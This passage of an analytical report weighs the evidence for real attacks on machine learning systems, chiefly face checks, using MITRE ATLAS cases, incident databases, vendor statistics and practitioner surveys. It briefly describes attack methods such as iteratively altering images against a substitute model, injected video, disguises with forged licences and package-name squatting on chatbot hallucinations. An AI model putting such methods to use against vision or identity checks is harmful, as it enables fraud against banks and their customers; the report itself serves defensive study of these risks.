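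Only two of the five incidents involving vision systems in ATLAS, those in Shanghai and California, were frauds that demonstrably succeeded against a deployed system. In the California case, the face comparison itself was correct. As far as MITRE's descriptions show, none of the five involved a gradient-based attack.

The Microsoft exercise most closely resembles the attacks in the research literature. According to the early *Case Studies Page*, a Microsoft team studied a publicly available version of the model, then built a program that kept altering an image until the model misread it. People couldn't see the changes, and the altered image also fooled the product. MITRE cites no public report of this exercise, of its own attack on a face identification service or of iProov's test, so readers have to trust the organisations that carried them out.

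The July 2026 release omits many known cases. It contains none of the face-check frauds in Hong Kong, Brazil and Nanjing, and no case involving a car, despite the well-known tests on Teslas. None of the 18 incidents has a bank as its named target, although banks help to run the project and criminals attack them.

The proportion of vision cases has also fallen. They made up four of the 11 on the early page and seven of the 33 that MITRE's *Updates* (2025) counted in September 2025. Only three of the 35 cases added since then involve vision. Most of the others concern language models and AI agents, where Cunningham and Dotter say the project has expanded its coverage. The fall is more likely to reflect declining interest in cameras among contributors than among attackers.

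### What the researcher found at Clearview AI

Clearview AI sells a face identification tool that searches publicly available photographs, and police forces are among its users. The company protected its source code with a password, but a faulty setting let anyone register an account. In April 2020 a researcher from the security company spiderSilk registered one and found login details for Clearview's live systems, copies of its apps, access tokens for its staff chat and keys to cloud storage that held 70,000 video samples.

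This was a serious security failure, but nobody is known to have deceived the face model. MITRE presents further harm only as hypothetical: attackers "could have" downloaded training data, and future releases of the app "could have been compromised". According to the early page, no adversarial machine learning techniques were used.

To manipulate a model using the exposed keys, an attacker would have needed permission to change files as well as read them, and MITRE doesn't mention whether the keys gave it. The altered files would also have had to be ones that Clearview used for training, and Clearview would have had to train a new model on them and release it without noticing the fault. The researcher's discovery doesn't establish how easy any of these steps would have been.

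A more direct danger is that someone with a company's login details may be able to copy or change its data without touching the model, just as the attacker who had broken into the small robots could change the steering command. The remedy in the Clearview case was a correct server setting, and a more robust face model would not have helped.

MITRE also applies its labels loosely. In January 2026 another researcher found exposed control panels for ClawdBot, a personal AI assistant, and used them to reach stored login details. MITRE labelled this an exercise, although it labelled the very similar discovery at Clearview an incident. Counting incidents in ATLAS therefore requires reading the entries first.

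### The same case in several databases

Searching more than one database doesn't necessarily produce more evidence. AVID's (2023) entry on Clearview is classed as an "ATLAS Case Study" and cites the same press articles as MITRE, so adding the two databases together would count one misconfigured server twice. The AVID entry does add its own classification, which puts the case under supply chain compromise.

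The AI Incident Database is much larger than ATLAS, which links to its incident number 898. It gathers press reports of harm involving AI, whether or not there was an attacker, so it is more useful than ATLAS for finding accidents but less useful for learning how an attack worked. It also includes ProKYC, under a title in which the tool "allegedly" helps with fraud. This is more cautious than MITRE's wording, but both databases rely on the same discovery by Cato Networks.

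"Incident" also means different things in the two databases. Researchers found that chatbots sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist, so an attacker could publish a harmful package under one of the invented names. MITRE classifies this as an exercise, while the AI Incident Database lists it as incident 731.

We can learn even less from the absence of a case. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database and found no adversarial examples, but this shows only that the press had not reported any they could recognise. Newspapers are unlikely to hear about an altered picture that got past a filter unnoticed.

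### How better detection can look like more attacks

The number of cases in ATLAS more than doubled in ten months, from 33 to 68. Over roughly the same period, MITRE made it easier to submit cases and began publishing new releases every month, so the increase is not enough to conclude that attacks on AI doubled. Statistics from companies that sell fraud detection have the same problem, but it is harder to see.

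These companies observe far more attempts than any public database records. Group-IB counted 8,065 injection attempts against one financial institution, more than 100 times the number of cases in ATLAS. The count is fairly clear because it covers one type of attack at one institution over eight months. Judging the risk, however, also requires the total number of applications. Assuming one attempt per application, 8,065 attempts would be about 8% of 100,000 applications but 0.08% of ten million. A single group with an automated tool could also have made most of the attempts.

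A percentage rise is harder to interpret than a count. A company that caught four attacks last year and 50 this year can announce a rise of 1,150%. Growth in the business can also produce a rise. If a supplier goes from one million face checks a year to three million, attacks will triple even if the rate stays at one in 1,000 checks.

The most misleading rises come from improvements in the detector. The number of attacks a company sees is

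attacks seen = attempts × share detected

Suppose that criminals make 1,000 attempts in one year and a company's software detects 20% of them, or 200. The next year they make 1,500 attempts, and the company's improved software detects 80%, or 1,200. The company can truthfully report that detected attacks rose by 500%, although attempts rose by only 50%.

| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
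| Attempts | 1,000 | 1,500 | +50% |
| Attacks detected | 200 | 1,200 | +500% |
| Attacks missed | 800 | 300 | −62.5% |

The last row matters most to the company's customers, and it moved in the opposite direction from the headline. Those customers are considerably safer in the second year, at least from attacks that get past this software.

The number of attacks a company detects can fall while attempts rise, when criminals find a method that is harder to detect. If attempts rise from 1,000 to 1,500 while the share detected falls from 80% to 20%, the company detects 800 attacks in the first year and 300 in the second. It would report a fall of 62.5%, although missed attacks grew from 200 to 1,200. A low count is therefore poor evidence that attackers have given up.

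A seller of fraud detection benefits when potential customers are worried, so it has a reason to advertise the number that rose most, though that number may still be accurate. Official totals based on bank reports can also be skewed. If a regulator warns banks about deepfakes and asks them to mention any in their reports, mentions will increase because staff have started to look.

Nobody knows what share of the fakes that a bank's applicants submit is caught by its software, because an attack it misses looks like an ordinary customer. Laboratory tests avoid this difficulty because the testers know how many fakes they presented.

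### Why organisations rarely disclose attacks

Many organisations can't disclose an attack because they don't know it happened. According to the early ATLAS page, machine learning systems in production have "little to no logging and alerting". A bank may record the loss from an undetected attack as a bad debt.

An organisation that does discover an attack has good reasons to keep quiet. Suppose the invented bank finds 30 false accounts that cost it $5,000 each, or $150,000 in total. If news of the fraud drives away 100 honest customers worth $2,000 each, the announcement costs $200,000, more than the fraud. Publishing may also invite questions from regulators and claims from victims, while most of the benefit goes to other banks, which can use the information to protect themselves.

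Secrecy can also protect other people for a while. A description of how somebody deceived one app could help criminals attack other apps from the same supplier before the supplier has fixed the weakness. That is a good reason to wait some weeks or months before disclosing an attack, but it doesn't justify never disclosing it.

Even companies that cooperate with researchers often insist on or receive anonymity, as the security company "Sigma" and the suppliers in the Homeland Security rally did. Researchers might have had less to publish without these arrangements, but a customer of "Sigma" can't find out that the results are about the detector it uses.

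MITRE has tried to change the incentives. In October 2024 it launched a scheme in which organisations that submit an AI incident can join a community that receives protected, anonymised data about other incidents (IT Brew, *MITRE debuts AI incident sharing initiative*, 2024). A bank that reports an incident can therefore get information about others in return, without the risk of bad publicity. Because the data are protected, outsiders can't tell how many reports about face checks the community has received. The lack of banks among the public incidents might mean that banks report privately, or that they don't report at all.

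### What a useful report would contain

An organisation could publish much better statistics without naming a customer or explaining a method. It would have to state the period, the type of attack and the number of checks it carried out, and estimate how many attacks its software misses. It could make that estimate by sending known fakes through the live system, mixed in with real applications, and counting how many of the fakes the software detects.

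Suppose that the invented bank receives 250,000 applications in each half of a year. It sends an extra 200 test fakes through its system in each half. In the first half the software flags 200 real applications as attacks and catches 40 of the test fakes, or 20%. In the second half, after an update, it flags 1,200 and catches 160 of the fakes, or 80%. Dividing the flagged applications by the share of test fakes caught gives

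200 / 0.20 = 1,000 attempts in the first half

1,200 / 0.80 = 1,500 attempts in the second half

Attacks made up about 0.4% of applications in the first half and 0.6% in the second, and the update accounts for most of the increase in detections.

The estimates are still rough. With only 200 test fakes, chance alone could put the true number of attempts anywhere from about 800 to 1,400 in the first half and from about 1,400 to 1,600 in the second, so attempts may hardly have risen. The method also assumes that criminals' fakes are about as hard to detect as the bank's own. If criminals have a technique that the testers don't know, the bank will underestimate the number of attempts. Staff would also need to check a sample of the flagged applications, because some will come from honest people with unusual phones.

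The bank should add the frauds it discovered later by other means, such as unpaid loans or complaints from victims of identity theft. These are the only direct evidence of attacks that got through. Because the bank discovers them late, it would have to revise its figures for earlier years, and the most recent year would always look better than it was.

A report on a single fraud should instead give the number of attempts and successes, and separate the money lost from the money that only passed through an account. It should identify which check accepted the false image, what that check compared it with, whether a person reviewed the result and how the organisation found out. If ID.me had published these details about the man in the wigs, the press would have had less reason to blame face recognition for a forged driving licence.

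## Interviews and surveys of practitioners

People who build and run machine learning systems may know of attacks that their employers never made public, and several research teams have asked them. Anonymous answers can reveal cases that are missing from every database, and interviews can show who in an organisation is responsible for defence. But practitioners can report only attacks that somebody noticed. Most participants did not work on vision, and nearly all answered in 2023 or earlier.

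### What 28 organisations feared in 2020

For *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations on behalf of Microsoft. At each, they spoke to a developer who built models and to whoever was responsible for security, sometimes the same person. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees, and most worked in fields such as cybersecurity, health care, government and banking. All had fairly mature machine learning projects.

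Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they did not protect their models. The paper also reports that 25 of the 28 lacked the right tools. This higher figure probably counts the three government bodies that gave no usable answer as having no tools. Only five organisations had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst worried far more about targeted phishing emails and malicious software than about attacks on models, which the analyst said looked "futuristic".

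The team then showed each organisation a list of 11 attacks and asked which one would harm it most. Ten chose poisoning and six chose model theft. Two chose adversarial examples, and nobody chose adversarial examples in the physical world, such as a patch on a road sign. The votes add up to 29, although there were 28 organisations with one vote each. The paper's breakdown of the organisations by industry also adds up to 29, so the team may have counted one of them twice. One vote more or less would not change the main result.

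Kumar and colleagues suggest that physical attacks got no votes because the organisations had no cars or drones. The list of attacks may also have affected the result. It had no entry for a forged licence, a mask or a face shown on a screen, so a bank whose main problem was fraud against its face check could not have voted for it. Kumar and colleagues also think that poisoning came first partly because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users had taught to post abuse, so publicity may have mattered too. The votes are therefore better evidence of what organisations had heard about in 2020 than of which attacks were likely.

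### Five attacks among 139 practitioners

In a survey, Grosse and colleagues asked 139 people whether anybody had ever circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four people, or 17.3%, said yes, and eight of them had seen it happen more than four times. The researchers then asked for a description.

| What the participant described | Replies |
|---|---|
| An attack on machine learning | 5 |
| A data breach | 6 |
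| Another kind of attack, such as stealing computing power | 4 |
| Nothing, or something too vague to classify | 9 |

Three of the five reported attacks on machine learning were evasion and two were poisoning. In one evasion case, people spammed a recruitment system to improve their chances of finding a job. In the other two, image recognition errors led autonomous vehicles to plan dangerous paths, but the participants who reported them doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. None of the five replies clearly describes a deliberate attack on a vision system.

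In one of the replies about poisoning, a participant said that employees of a partner company who labelled training data had delayed or sabotaged the work because they feared that automation would replace them. Outside researchers might not think of such attackers. The participant didn't specify the kind of data, but vision models also depend on people who label images, and those people already have access that an outsider would have to break in to get.

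Three of the 139 participants (2.2%) described evasion. If they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval, which is the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well, would be about 0.7% to 6.2%. But the researchers recruited through their own contacts and online communities, and nine people declined after looking at the questionnaire, mostly because they knew too little or found the topic irrelevant. That probably raised the rate. As many as 35 participants may have been academics without industry experience, which would have lowered the rate because they had less chance to see an attack. If all nine vague replies had described evasion, the rate would be 12 in 139, or 8.6%.

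The survey provides even less information about vision. Only eight participants (5.7%) worked for computer vision organisations. If 31% of such organisations had suffered an attack, a random group of eight would still include no victim about one time in 20.

The number also depends on how the researchers asked. Later in the questionnaire, one participant mentioned users who tested comments to learn what triggered a spam filter and then shared the results. This is deliberate evasion and closely resembles how people shared tricks for passing Discord's age check. But it came up under a question about leaks of training data and isn't among the five. Another participant had seen evasion and poisoning during a security test, so those were exercises, not real attacks.

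Practitioners may also see attacks without connecting them to the term a researcher uses. For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2021) interviewed 15 people at European start-ups. One, who worked in cybersecurity, had seen many cases of ordinary criminals committing partly automated fraud by exploiting gaps in the AI or the process around it, and thought these criminals had probably never heard of adversarial machine learning. This is consistent with the simple alterations researchers found on phishing pages. A colleague who took "adversarial machine learning" to mean calculated patterns could have seen the same fraud and truthfully said they had never come across an attack.

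### Reasons for dismissing evasion

Grosse and colleagues also gave their 139 participants a short description of each attack, without its name, and asked how relevant it was and why. For evasion, 54 people explained why it was relevant and 49 explained why it was not. The table below lists the most common reasons for dismissing it, with notes in the last column on whether each would hold for a camera that strangers can approach or an app that accepts their selfies.

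| Reason for dismissing evasion | Replies | Would it hold for a system open to strangers? |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers cannot get at the data | 11 | No, because they supply the picture |
| The attack is irrelevant to this use | 10 | Only if a wrong answer does little harm |
| No attacker would be motivated | 7 | Not if passing the check is worth money |
| A defence is in place | 4 | Only if it covers what the camera sees |
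| The attack is hard to carry out | 3 | Not if a photograph or mask is enough |

Many organisations have good reason to worry less about attacks because attackers lack access to their systems' inputs. One participant's system analysed podcasts stored by several distributors, so an attacker would have had to alter the audio at more than one of them. A hospital that analyses only its own scans is in a similar position. But a bank that lets people open accounts on their phones has to accept pictures from people it doesn't know.

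The defences that people named can also miss attacks made in front of the camera. One participant relied on access controls, logging, monitoring and encryption to stop anyone from altering the data. Encryption protects a picture on its way from the phone to the server, but it doesn't stop someone from presenting a false face to the camera. Some of the start-up employees in Bieringer and colleagues' interviews reasoned in the same way. When the interviewers asked about evasion, one replied that an attacker would need to know which keys the company used. Somebody breaking into a server would need them, but Jaklitsch got past ID.me's check without them, using a wig and a forged licence.

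Seven of the 15 start-up employees doubted that attackers had the motive or the ability. A person who worked in medicine couldn't see what anyone would gain by fooling the company's model, a fair point for many medical systems.

One of the two participants who worked in computer vision knew that some users might try to get unsafe picture uploads past the company's filter, but wasn't concerned because the company hadn't seen much of this. That is a weaker reason, because the company wouldn't necessarily see a picture that had got past the filter.

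### What outsiders can reach

Since practitioners may not notice attacks, researchers can also ask whether an attack would be possible. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 practitioners between April and July 2023. They asked whether people outside the company could see or alter the training data, submit inputs, see the outputs or get hold of the model.

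Only 4.1% of the 271 participants, about 11 people, said that outsiders could both obtain the model and submit inputs, as a white-box attack requires. Another 34.6% said that outsiders could submit inputs but not access the model, which can be enough for a black-box attack. Both percentages are of all participants, including those who skipped the relevant questions, so the shares among those who answered would be higher.

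An attacker who experiments also needs enough queries. About 16% of participants allowed outsiders fewer than 100 queries and about as many set no limit, while only 4.8% set a limit between 100 and 1,000. The researchers compared these answers with 11 published attacks, eight of which needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, and concluded that academics study a range that is rare in practice. The mismatch is smaller than it sounds, because systems without a limit also allow that many queries. An attack that needs 1,000 queries would have enough against 24% of the participants' systems.

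These figures are weak evidence about computer vision, because most of the systems in the survey probably didn't analyse images. More than half of the participants worked with inputs of at most 1,000 numbers, whereas even the 48-by-48-pixel image that Chrome's phishing detector makes from each screenshot has 2,304 pixels. Outside access is much more common than 34.6% among face checks, because remote checks require customers to submit images of their faces. The limit on attempts is therefore more important. A bank that locks an applicant out after ten failures belongs in the group that allows fewer than 100 queries, and an attacker would have to experiment elsewhere, as MITRE's team did with a substitute model.

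Grosse and colleagues also tested whether practitioners who knew more about AI security gave outsiders less access. They found no significant relationship, and suggest that access may depend instead on the business model or the type of application. If so, training developers would not reduce access to a system that has to be open, and the organisation would have to limit attempts or reduce what an attacker can gain.

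### Who is supposed to defend the model

Practitioners who train models may not know that anyone attacks models. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers recruited through the freelancing website Upwork. Nearly half had never heard of attacks on machine learning, and only one had put any defence in place.

Mink and colleagues looked for the causes and found that practitioners learn what others require of them. Clients and managers set project requirements but rarely knew enough to ask for protection against such attacks. Companies required security training, but it covered passwords, phishing and file access. University courses seldom helped. Three participants had encountered the subject at university, and each could name at least one threat, but none could describe a defence in concrete terms. One participant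 knew only from a podcast that people get around image detection.

The exception was a participant who worked on military intelligence and saw such attacks "all the time". Even there, clients often didn't ask for protection, and the participant's team had to convince the companies supplying its data that the danger was real.

Responsibility was unclear in many of these companies. Model developers and security staff worked separately and seldom talked, so each group could assume the other was handling the problem. Four of the 15 start-up employees had likewise told Bieringer and colleagues that attacks on models were someone else's concern, such as a client's or another team's.

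Many organisations also leave the problem to their suppliers. Ten of the 28 organisations in Kumar and colleagues' interviews bought machine learning as an online service, and one said it expected the provider to supply robust models. Another 16 built models with free toolkits such as TensorFlow and PyTorch. Many security analysts assumed that the large companies behind these toolkits had already tested them against attacks, but using a toolkit doesn't make the resulting models resistant. By 2023, 48.1% of the 271 practitioners took models from third parties and trained them further, and only about a quarter used no third-party models.

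Relying on a supplier can make sense because a company that sells face checks to 50 banks sees attacks on all of them and can spread the cost of a specialist team. But the supplier doesn't decide how much money a new account can move or whether customer service can overrule a rejection. Vendors also disagree about how much of the route from camera to server they should protect, as Allgrove said. If a bank believes that its supplier protects the whole route but the supplier protects only the model, nobody is checking for a substituted camera.

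In the most recent of these studies, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a conference in 2023. Five had come across security weaknesses in machine learning projects. About two-thirds thought that security measures would mainly affect a model's accuracy, a belief that would give a team with performance targets a reason to avoid them.

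Kakkad and colleagues also report that people with a background in security were more concerned about attacks, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference. The sample of 12 people is too small to rely on. The researchers ran six tests, and only one result would remain significant after a standard correction for the number of tests. That result links concern to a background in privacy, but the paper's table and text appear to be inconsistent about whether this means education or work experience. The survey of 139 people is better evidence that relevant knowledge is linked to concern, since the 40 who said they knew about attacks on machine learning were significantly more concerned about them than the other 99. But people who were already worried may have gone on to learn more.

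In the academic part of the comparison, 15 students tried two exercises, including one in which they poisoned a chatbot's training data. Afterwards, more of them agreed that machine learning and security are connected. The exercises used text, so they don't show whether such training would help people protect computer vision systems.

### What counts as a defence

Mink and colleagues found that only one of 21 participants had put a defence in place, while nine of the 15 people in Bieringer and colleagues' start-up interviews believed they already had techniques that worked as defences. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Mink and colleagues asked about measures against attacks on models, whereas Bieringer and colleagues counted anything that makes an attack harder, whatever its purpose. Some of the start-ups had people check the model's results to improve quality, and one retrained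 its model on cases where its predictions were uncertain. Either practice could also obstruct an attacker, though nobody had introduced it for that reason.

A model developer may not know about other protections. In the earlier example, the bank's risk department is responsible for the $500 cap on new accounts, which prevents many frauds, but a data scientist at the bank could truthfully say that nobody had defended the face model. The 22 organisations that told Kumar and colleagues they did not secure their machine learning systems may therefore have been less exposed than their answers suggest.

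A company can remove an accidental defence without knowing it. For example, it may employ people to check quality, then dismiss them once the model becomes accurate enough on ordinary customers. If nobody has recorded that these people also catch forged documents, the company can lose its main protection.

### Monitoring and incident plans

None of the 21 people whom Mink and colleagues interviewed monitored their models for attacks. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues found that most security engineers could neither detect an attack on a machine learning system nor respond to one. The 2023 survey of 271 practitioners included questions about how easily they would detect an attack. The answers, on a scale from 1 to 100, were spread evenly around 50, and the researchers discarded them as uninformative. Many of the participants may have been guessing.

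Survey rates, like vendors' counts, leave out attacks that nobody noticed. If each victim suffered one attack and teams noticed only one attack in ten, a survey in which 2% of respondents reported an attack would correspond to a true rate of 20%. Nobody has measured the share of attacks that teams notice.

Kumar and colleagues recommended that developers log the important events in a machine learning system and send the logs to the software that security teams already use. They also wanted a public catalogue of attacks, modelled on MITRE's ATT&CK, and ATLAS has since become that catalogue. The other gaps they listed included a lack of written plans for responding to an attack, methods for investigating a damaged model and ways of repairing it. One engineer accepted that any system could be fooled but wanted to know the worst possible outcome.

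A useful plan for a bank's face check would answer that engineer's question first. If staff find 30 accounts with suspiciously similar selfies, somebody needs the authority to send new applications to human reviewers the same day. The bank also needs to keep enough pictures and phone records to search for other accounts opened in the same way. It needs a contact at the supplier too, because the supplier's other customers may also be under attack.

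Organisations also need a way to describe what happened in an attack. Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that existing schemes for reporting ordinary security breaches or AI accidents don't cover attacks on AI systems well enough, at a time when regulators increasingly require reports. In the survey of 139 people, nine of the 24 who had seen a circumvention left the description blank or wrote something that nobody could classify. Some may have been in a hurry or bound by confidentiality, but others may not have known how to describe it.

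### Neglect or a sensible priority

Low spending on defences could mean organisations are neglecting a danger or have sensibly put other dangers first. Mink and colleagues lean towards the first explanation. They argue that attacks on deployed systems are real, but their examples are a poisoned malware detector, the chatbot Tay and an attack on Ant Group's face recognition, which is apparently the Shanghai tax case. Many of the defences their participants lacked, such as training a model on adversarial examples, would not have been the obvious remedy for the injected video in that case.

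How practitioners reached their decisions is better evidence of neglect. Somebody who has never heard of an attack can't have weighed the damage it could do. An analyst who thinks that a free toolkit makes models secure, or that encryption stops evasion, has based a decision on a false belief, even if the decision turns out to be harmless.

Other findings support the view that organisations have their priorities right. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) collected 32 security incidents involving AI and found that many resulted from failures to follow ordinary good practice in security and privacy. An organisation that has left a server open, as Clearview AI did, should close it before worrying about patterns calculated to fool its models. However, ordinary breaches are easier to notice and explain, so they are probably overrepresented among known incidents.

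In the survey of 139 practitioners, organisations had more defences if they had already been attacked, expected to become a target, or had used machine learning in production for longer. Organisation size made no significant difference. One would expect this pattern if organisations spend money where they see a risk.

But the defences could explain the reported attacks, rather than the other way round, because an organisation with more defences may notice more attacks. The researchers also counted general measures, such as documentation and plans for a safe shutdown, which do not necessarily make a model harder to fool. If organisations do wait for an attack before they prepare, they will have little protection against the first one.

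How far either reading applies to vision is uncertain, because few participants in any of these studies worked with cameras.

| Study | When people answered | Participants | Connection with vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | By early 2020 | 28 organisations | Apparently no cars or drones |
| Bieringer and colleagues | Probably 2020 | 15 start-up employees | Two worked in computer vision |
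| Grosse and colleagues, first survey | By 2022 | 139 practitioners | 5.7% in computer vision organisations |
| Mink and colleagues | By 2023 | 21 practitioners | At least two worked with images |
| Grosse and colleagues, second survey | 2023 | 271 practitioners | 9.2% in the car industry or its suppliers |
| Kakkad and colleagues | 2023 or later | 12 professionals, 15 students | Seven professionals knew a type of network common in vision |

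The date of the start-up interviews is an inference. The paper dates them to between April and July 2019 but also says that COVID-19 forced the researchers to hold them remotely, so the year is probably a misprint.

Companies that sell face checks are likely to be better prepared than the practitioners in these studies. Their customers ask for certificates, and laboratories test their products with masks and injected video, so they face the outside requirements that Mink's participants lacked. The poor results in the Homeland Security rally show that such requirements don't guarantee a good product. Still, the companies that entered knew that people attack face checks, while a bank that buys the software may have nobody on staff who knows this.

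Whether low spending is sensible also depends on what the money would buy. Suppose a bank believes that deceived face checks cost it $20,000 a year, and a better system would halve the loss for $100,000 a year. The bank would save $10,000, so it should keep its money and spend it on something like phishing. However, the $20,000 includes only the frauds that the bank has recognised. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the real loss is $500,000, most of it recorded as bad debts. The better system would then save $250,000, but on average it would save only

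0.9 × $10,000 + 0.1 × $250,000 = $34,000

which is still less than its price. Refusing to buy it is the right decision on what the bank knows.

The same bank should still investigate how much it loses to fraud. If it found a loss of $500,000, it could buy the better system and gain $150,000 a year after paying for it. With a 10% chance of that result, the investigation is worth up to $15,000 in the first year alone. For that sum, the bank could send some known fakes through its own check, as described earlier, and have staff re-examine a sample of unpaid loans. A team that had done this and found little fraud could reasonably say that its low spending reflected its priorities. The 21 people whom Mink and colleagues interviewed could not say this, because none of them had been looking for attacks.
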